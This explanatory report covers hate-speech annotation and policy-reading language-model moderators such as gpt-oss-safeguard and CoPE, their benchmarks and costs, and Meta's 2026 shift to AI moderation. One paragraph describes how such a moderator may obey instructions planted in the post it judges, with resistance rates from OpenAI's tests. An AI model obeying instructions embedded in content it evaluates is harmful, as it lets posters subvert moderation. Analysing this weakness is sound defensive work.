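Annotators' backgrounds affect what they notice. Studies summarized by Röttger and colleagues found that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to rate random comments as toxic. In *STAR*, members of the attacked group were more likely than outsiders to judge that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule. Outsiders can therefore both see harm in harmless speech and miss harm that a target would notice.

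None of these studies measured whether annotators knew a particular code, and identity is only a rough guide to what they know. A Jewish annotator may know the juice box emoji, but a new term from a neo-Nazi forum might be familiar only to its members and the people who monitor them. Crowd workers can't be relied on to know such codes, since they picked the right meaning of a dog whistle less than half the time in the test by Kruk and colleagues.

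Most datasets nevertheless settle the label by majority vote. If each annotator independently has a probability *p* of recognizing a code, the probability that a majority of *n* annotators does so (for odd *n*) is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. In this invented example, one person in five knows a code, and each annotator has a 5% chance of seeing a code in a harmless post.

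| Annotators per post | Majority recognizes the code | At least one recognizes it | At least one sees a code in a harmless post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 49% | 14% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% | 23% |
| 11 | 1% | 91% | 43% |

Hiring more annotators usually makes a label more reliable, but when most annotators miss an implied meaning, it makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. The annotators who caught the meaning then look careless in the statistics because they disagree with the majority.

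Counting a post as coded whenever at least one annotator says so would be no better. If five annotators labeled 10,000 posts, 100 of which contained the code, this rule would correctly mark 67 of those 100 and wrongly mark about 2,240 of the others.

Both people and software sometimes mistake harmless texts for hate. Research assistants for *Latent Hatred* reviewed 4,909 tweets that crowd workers had labeled as implicit hate and rejected 756 of them, about 15%, as not hateful. The classifier trained on the finished data gave too much weight to words such as "Jew" and "Black", and associated any discussion of diversity with white grievance. In the audit of commercial services by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jews, although half of the 400 were harmless. According to *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, from the Annenberg School for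 Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group the slur targets.

Annotators who have just studied a glossary may also mistake literal uses for coded ones, because they know that "bankers" can mean Jews and are looking for examples. The results of Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the question annotators are asked could add to this error. An annotator asked only whether a code is present, with no consequences for the writer, may say yes more readily than one asked whether the post breaks a rule.

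Written records make it possible to use the knowledge of a minority of annotators without accepting every suspicion. An annotator who sees a code writes down the implied statement, the words that carry it and the evidence, such as other posts in which the same people use the word in the same way. A second person who knows the community can then check the claim. If several annotators independently write the same unexpected interpretation, they have probably recognized a real code, but if each writes a different one, the post may have no hidden meaning.

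## Language models that moderate by reading the written policy

An ordinary toxicity classifier learns a platform's rules only from labeled examples, so when the platform changes a rule, annotators have to label new examples and developers have to retrain the classifier. A policy-reading model is a language model that receives the written rules with each post and decides whether the post breaks them. If the town forum wanted to ban posts like "Methodism is a plague on this town", its administrator could rewrite one sentence of the rule, and the model would apply the new wording to the next post.

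OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests using them to find, for example, fake reviews on a shopping site or gaming forum posts about cheating. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* describes a similar model that returns a score instead of a verdict, so the site still has to choose a threshold.

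Some safety models can't follow a new policy even when given one. Meta trained Llama Guard on a fixed list of harms. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested it on random posts from the social network Bluesky. Its F1 was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model Meta built it from. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

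### From the policy to a verdict

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum's software would handle the post about Methodism like this:

1. It puts the policy and the required answer format in the part of the prompt reserved for the developer, and the post in the part reserved for the user. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such models, uses this arrangement.
2. The model writes out its reasoning. It should note that the post names a religion and compares it to a disease, but that the rule covers only attacks on people.
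3. The model gives its conclusion, in this case that the post is allowed.
4. The software leaves the post up, removes it or sends it to a moderator, depending on how the forum uses these conclusions.

The administrator can read the model's reasoning and may discover that a sentence in the policy is unclear. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. If a forum copied the reasoning into a removal notice, it might cite a rule that isn't in the policy.

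CoPE, from the American company Zentropi, answers with a single digit and gives no reasons. Its prompt contains the policy, the post and an instruction to answer "1" if the post meets any of the policy's criteria and "0" if it doesn't. The probability the model assigns to the digit can serve as a measure of confidence, but Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, which describes the second version, warns that thresholds chosen for the first version don't carry over.

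Both designs have a weakness that an ordinary classifier lacks. Because the model follows written instructions, it may also follow instructions in the post it is judging. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models produce a phrase that a higher-ranking instruction had forbidden. The larger model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%. These tests imitated a chat, so they don't measure how often instructions in a post would change a moderation verdict.

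### Accuracy and cost

In OpenAI's main test, gpt-oss-safeguard received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool. The figures are low partly because a single error under any policy made the whole text count as wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but with ten, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right for only about half the texts, if its errors were independent.

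Zentropi compared newer models on seven subjects, using policies and posts that were not in CoPE's training data. In the table, false alarms lower a model's precision and misses lower its recall.

| Model | Average F1, seven subjects | Hate speech: precision / recall | Toxic speech: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.81 | 86% / 88% | 76% / 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 88% / 93% | 41% / 100% |
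| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 78% / 98% | 46% / 97% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.75 | 81% / 87% | 46% / 94% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.52 | 56% / 87% | 37% / 52% |

The toxicity column is the most informative, because Zentropi defines toxicity unusually narrowly, as incivility toward other participants in the conversation. GPT-5.4 flagged every violation, but the policy allowed 59% of the posts it flagged. It seems to have applied a broader definition of toxicity than the policy's. CoPE made this mistake less often, though it had an advantage because its developers wrote the test policies and supervised the labels. The sample also seems to have been small, since all the recall figures for toxicity are consistent with a total of just 33 violating posts.

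OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to run on everything a platform publishes. In some of OpenAI's own recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. For risks such as self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts its reasoning model examines. CoPE needs less computing power because it produces one digit instead of hundreds of words. Its first version answers in under a fifth of a second on a single data-center chip.

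Majumdar and colleagues paid between $17 and $63 to run a GPT model once over 4,000 Bluesky posts, depending on how much of the policy they included. That is about 0.4 to 1.6 cents per post, which a forum with a thousand comments a day could easily afford. But for a hundred billion posts, even the lowest price would come to about $425 million.

### Wording, purpose and the model's own idea of harm

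Zentropi trained CoPE to apply the plain meaning of a policy, as platforms require of their at-scale reviewers (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025, *CoPE*). Dave Willner, one of CoPE's developers, drafted Facebook's detailed rules in 2009.

Their method, contradictory example training, pairs the same post with different policies, so that the correct answer is "1" under one policy and "0" under another. A model that has learned only what hate speech usually looks like will get one of the two wrong, so a model has to read the policy to get both right. For some subjects, the team wrote about 15 to 25 versions of the policy, from very permissive to very strict.

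This works only if each policy makes the right label clear for each post. To find unclear passages, the team had a language model paraphrase a policy. An automated tool then labeled the same posts under both versions, and people examined the posts whose labels differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed closely, with an F1 above 0.9. A platform could use the same procedure to find ambiguous sentences in its own rules, whatever model it uses.

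The team also left out any criterion that required the model to guess a writer's intent or check a fact. Facebook's satire exception would not qualify, because as worded it depends on intent. A criterion based on whether a post visibly attributes a hateful statement to someone else would fit better. If CoPE works as intended, it will allow "Methodism is a plague on this town" under the forum's current rule, as would a reviewer who applied the rule literally.

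General-purpose language models have had no such training, and they take both wording and purpose into account. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tested this with short stories about everyday rules. In one, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb its customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule without disturbing anyone, while a squawking parrot disturbs customers even though the rule only mentions dogs. In the other stories, the character violated both the wording and the purpose, or neither. In the first experiment, 115 people and four language models rated how strongly they agreed that the character had broken the rule.

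A rule's wording and its purpose both affected every model's ratings. To check that the models weren't just repeating published results, the researchers also wrote new stories after the models' training cutoffs. Breaking a rule's wording raised people's ratings by 3.1 points in the published stories and 2.8 in the new ones. For the models, the effect of wording was 3.1 to 4.2 points in the published stories and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones. The effect of purpose was 1.7 to 2.6 points in the published stories and 2.4 to 3.2 in the new ones. So the models gave wording more weight than purpose in the published stories, but the two effects were closer in the new ones.

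Later experiments brought the total to 13 models. Reasoning for longer made no detectable difference for most of the models that can do it, but gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to a rule's purpose when they did. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, and it has the same low, medium and high reasoning settings. A developer who chooses the high setting for accuracy might therefore also get a less literal reading of the rules, unless OpenAI's further training removed this tendency.

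These were harmless stories about dogs, shoes and parks, and nobody in them was trying to outwit a moderator. A moderating model may also be influenced by what it has learned to treat as offensive, whatever the rule and its purpose. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) looked for this by giving more than 20 language models the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, each of which allowed everything it did not forbid. For example, the rules for shopping reviews forbade all insults, while those for live esports chat allowed most insults except those about gender.

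GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues think that models react to offensive words even when the rules allow them. GPT-5.4's toxicity results support this explanation, but the drop in precision exaggerates the problem. General insults, the most common label in the collection, violate only the shopping rules. A model that flagged every rude text would therefore have lower precision under the esports rules, because fewer of those texts would be violations. The share of permitted texts that each model flagged would be a better measure.

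In a second task, the models had to name every violation in each of 1,400 texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 with all labels pooled, but 0.54 with categories weighted equally, because it did worse on rare categories such as disability. If a post contains an obvious insult and a veiled attack on a religion, a model that stops at the insult will leave the post up on a site that allows insults. Scores on this task may favor some models, because three language models supplied most of the answer key, and people decided only when all three disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three, was also among the top scorers.

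Reasoning at length before answering didn't help consistently. It lowered DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 for naming violations from 0.57 to 0.47 but raised its average under the changing rules from 0.60 to 0.65. It also took seven times as long. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which introduced a policy-reading model from Nvidia, reports that reasoning raised the model's F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 under a policy for a game but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for film. A site would have to test both settings on its own policy.

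### What happens when the prompt explains the rule

A developer who wants a model to consider a rule's purpose can state that purpose in the prompt. Suppose the town forum's prompt contains only the three conditions of its rule, and the administrator adds: "This rule exists so that people of every faith can take part without being treated with contempt." A model might then judge the following posts differently. The verdicts shown are plausible but do not come from a test.

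| Post | Conditions only | Conditions and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Methodism is a plague on this town." | Allowed | Probably removed |
| "We Methodists are vermin around a cake stall." | Removed | Probably allowed |
| "Methodism was a plague on my childhood, and I'm glad I left." | Allowed | Uncertain |

The added sentence probably corrects the first two verdicts, but it makes the third unpredictable. The former Methodist expresses contempt for the religion while describing her own life, and two models could reasonably disagree about her post. She also can't work out the verdict from the three conditions before she posts. The Oversight Board's objection to removals under the spirit of the policy applies here too, and publishing the purpose would only partly answer it.

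Majumdar and colleagues gave models Bluesky's short definitions of each type of harmful content, then measured the average effect of adding the principles behind the policy, detailed rules and exceptions, or both. Because Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' instructions, the detailed rules came from Hive, a company whose software does some of Bluesky's labeling. Adding the details to the definitions roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Adding the principles also reduced flagging when the prompt had no details, but increased it slightly when the prompt already had them.

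Each model gave the same verdict 95% to 96% of the time, whichever version it received. Adding a purpose may therefore change few decisions, but those are likely to involve borderline posts, where users most need to know what to expect.

A site could ask the model separately whether a post meets the written conditions and whether it does what the rule was meant to prevent. If the answers differed, a person would decide. This would cost about twice as much, but it would bring technical compliance to a moderator's attention without letting the model invent a new rule. Meta's escalation process has a similar aim, but it relies on reviewers to escalate posts, and none did in the Knin case.

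### Implicit hate and disagreement between models

OpenAI and Zentropi don't report separate results for implicit hate, so evidence about it comes mostly from general-purpose models. Those models miss implicit hate and also flag harmless posts, as they did with sarcasm in the Turkish test by Metin and Keküllüoğlu.

Hate speech also seems to be relatively hard for policy-reading models. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested moderation systems on harmful chatbot answers, with 100 examples in each of 11 categories. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 71% of the hate speech and GPT-5.2 caught 64%, which was each model's lowest rate in any category by a narrow margin. Chatbot answers may differ from what people post, and the test did not separate implicit hate from open hate.

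A written policy makes it easier to handle a known code. The administrator can add a line explaining that the juice box emoji sometimes refers to Jews, and the model can use this immediately, without new labels. Zentropi notes that CoPE can't make judgments that depend on outside facts unless the prompt supplies them. Someone still has to discover the code first, and the model still has to recognize posts about actual drinks.

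A company's choice of model also affects the outcome. In 2025 Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania compared seven moderation systems and found that they often disagreed about the same content. Girón and colleagues conclude from such research that language models don't share a single, stable notion of hate speech. A company that changes models may therefore change what its users can post, even if its written rules stay the same.

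Giving two models the same policy reduces disagreement between them but doesn't eliminate it. Majumdar and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 all of Bluesky's rules and asked them to cite the passages they relied on. The models usually agreed. When they didn't, Gemma often labeled a post rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labeled it safe, citing the exceptions to that definition. Human moderators have similar disagreements, and clearer wording about which passage takes priority might help both models and moderators agree more often.

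### Meta's second opinion

Meta has used language models more cautiously than these experiments might suggest. According to the Oversight Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the models gave second opinions, mainly on content already flagged for removal, and were not used to review the two posts with monkey emojis.

A second opinion of this kind can prevent wrongful removals, but it can't find anything new. If an older classifier flags a share *r*₁ of the harmful posts, and the language model confirms a share *r*₂ of those, the combined system catches

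*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂,

which can never exceed *r*₁. Suppose a site has 100 coded insults and the older classifier flags 10 of them. A language model that recognizes 80% of such insults will confirm eight. If it read all 100 and did equally well, it would catch 80. Improving the language model can add at most two insults to the eight, because it never receives the other 90.

OpenAI's combination of small classifiers and a reasoning model has the same limit in principle. But OpenAI sets the small classifiers to send the reasoning model nearly everything that might be relevant, while Meta's classifiers prioritized explicit violations.

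In the Bluesky experiment, Majumdar and colleagues selected 1,000 unlabeled posts that resembled ones the platform had labeled, and human annotators judged 35% of the sample harmful. Gemini 3.5 found 87% of the harmful posts, and 80% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Such a sample would miss many coded posts, though, because they look more like harmless posts than like ones the platform has labeled.

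### Whether the March 2026 rollout changed this

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools Meta was testing use large language models. Meta said it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology consistently outperformed its existing systems in all its tests.

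In some areas the new systems do more than recheck flagged content. Meta said that they found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as its reviewers. It gave no comparable result for hate speech, and it has focused its own searches on illegal and severe content such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. A coded insult that no classifier flags and no user reports may therefore still never reach a language model, and nothing Meta published in March rules this out.

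The outlook is better for posts that users report. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, and that the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Users had reported both monkey emoji posts, so a language model might now review similar posts, but it would have to recognize an insult that human reviewers missed.

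Meta's training data could make that harder. The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A model trained on cases like the Knin cartoon, which about 40 reviewers allowed, could learn their narrow reading of the rule. Meta didn't say in either of its March announcements whether its models also receive the written rules with each post. The company has also told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark. Given the differences that Fasching and Lelkes found, this switch could change which posts Meta allows, even though the company says its Community Standards aren't changing.

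### Meta's figures and its employees' concerns

Meta says that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and catch 10% more real violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the figures come from internal tests, and that the available accounts don't explain what counted as a mistake or which languages were tested. If reviewers get 10 of every 100 decisions wrong, the systems would get about 8.7 wrong, which is a modest improvement. The systems could also do worse than average on sarcasm or less common languages.

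Employees gave The Guardian a different account in November 2026. They said that some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, and that the automated systems misunderstood context, especially outside English, and often removed harmless posts. Each fault affects more people because the systems work so fast. Users also find it harder than before to reach someone who can reverse a decision. Meta denied enforcing its rules selectively against political opponents or activists and said that users can still appeal.

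Both accounts could be accurate. A system can make fewer mistakes per decision than people and still do more damage if it makes many more decisions, or if fewer people are left to correct its mistakes. The employees spoke anonymously, gave no error rates, and said that even staff find the systems opaque. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that language models work alongside older filtering and ranking algorithms, which makes it hard to establish what caused a particular removal.

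Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents between January and June 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 on those platforms in all of 2025. Infobae points out that these figures don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. The increase could also be partly due to more people knowing about the group.

Meta's published statistics don't settle the matter either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter. But 0.1% of a hundred billion is a hundred million, so Meta could still have made a very large number of mistakes. The share of removals that were wrong would be more useful. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much forbidden content remains on its platforms. If the measuring system misses the same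 coded posts as the enforcement system, the statistics won't include those posts even though they are still on the site.

Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the four leaders of the Oversight Board, responded to the rollout within days in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". They asked for regular audits based on the systems' actual performance, and for Meta to publish the results of its testing and red teaming across cultures and conflict zones. In June the Board also recommended human review of difficult appeals against disabled accounts.
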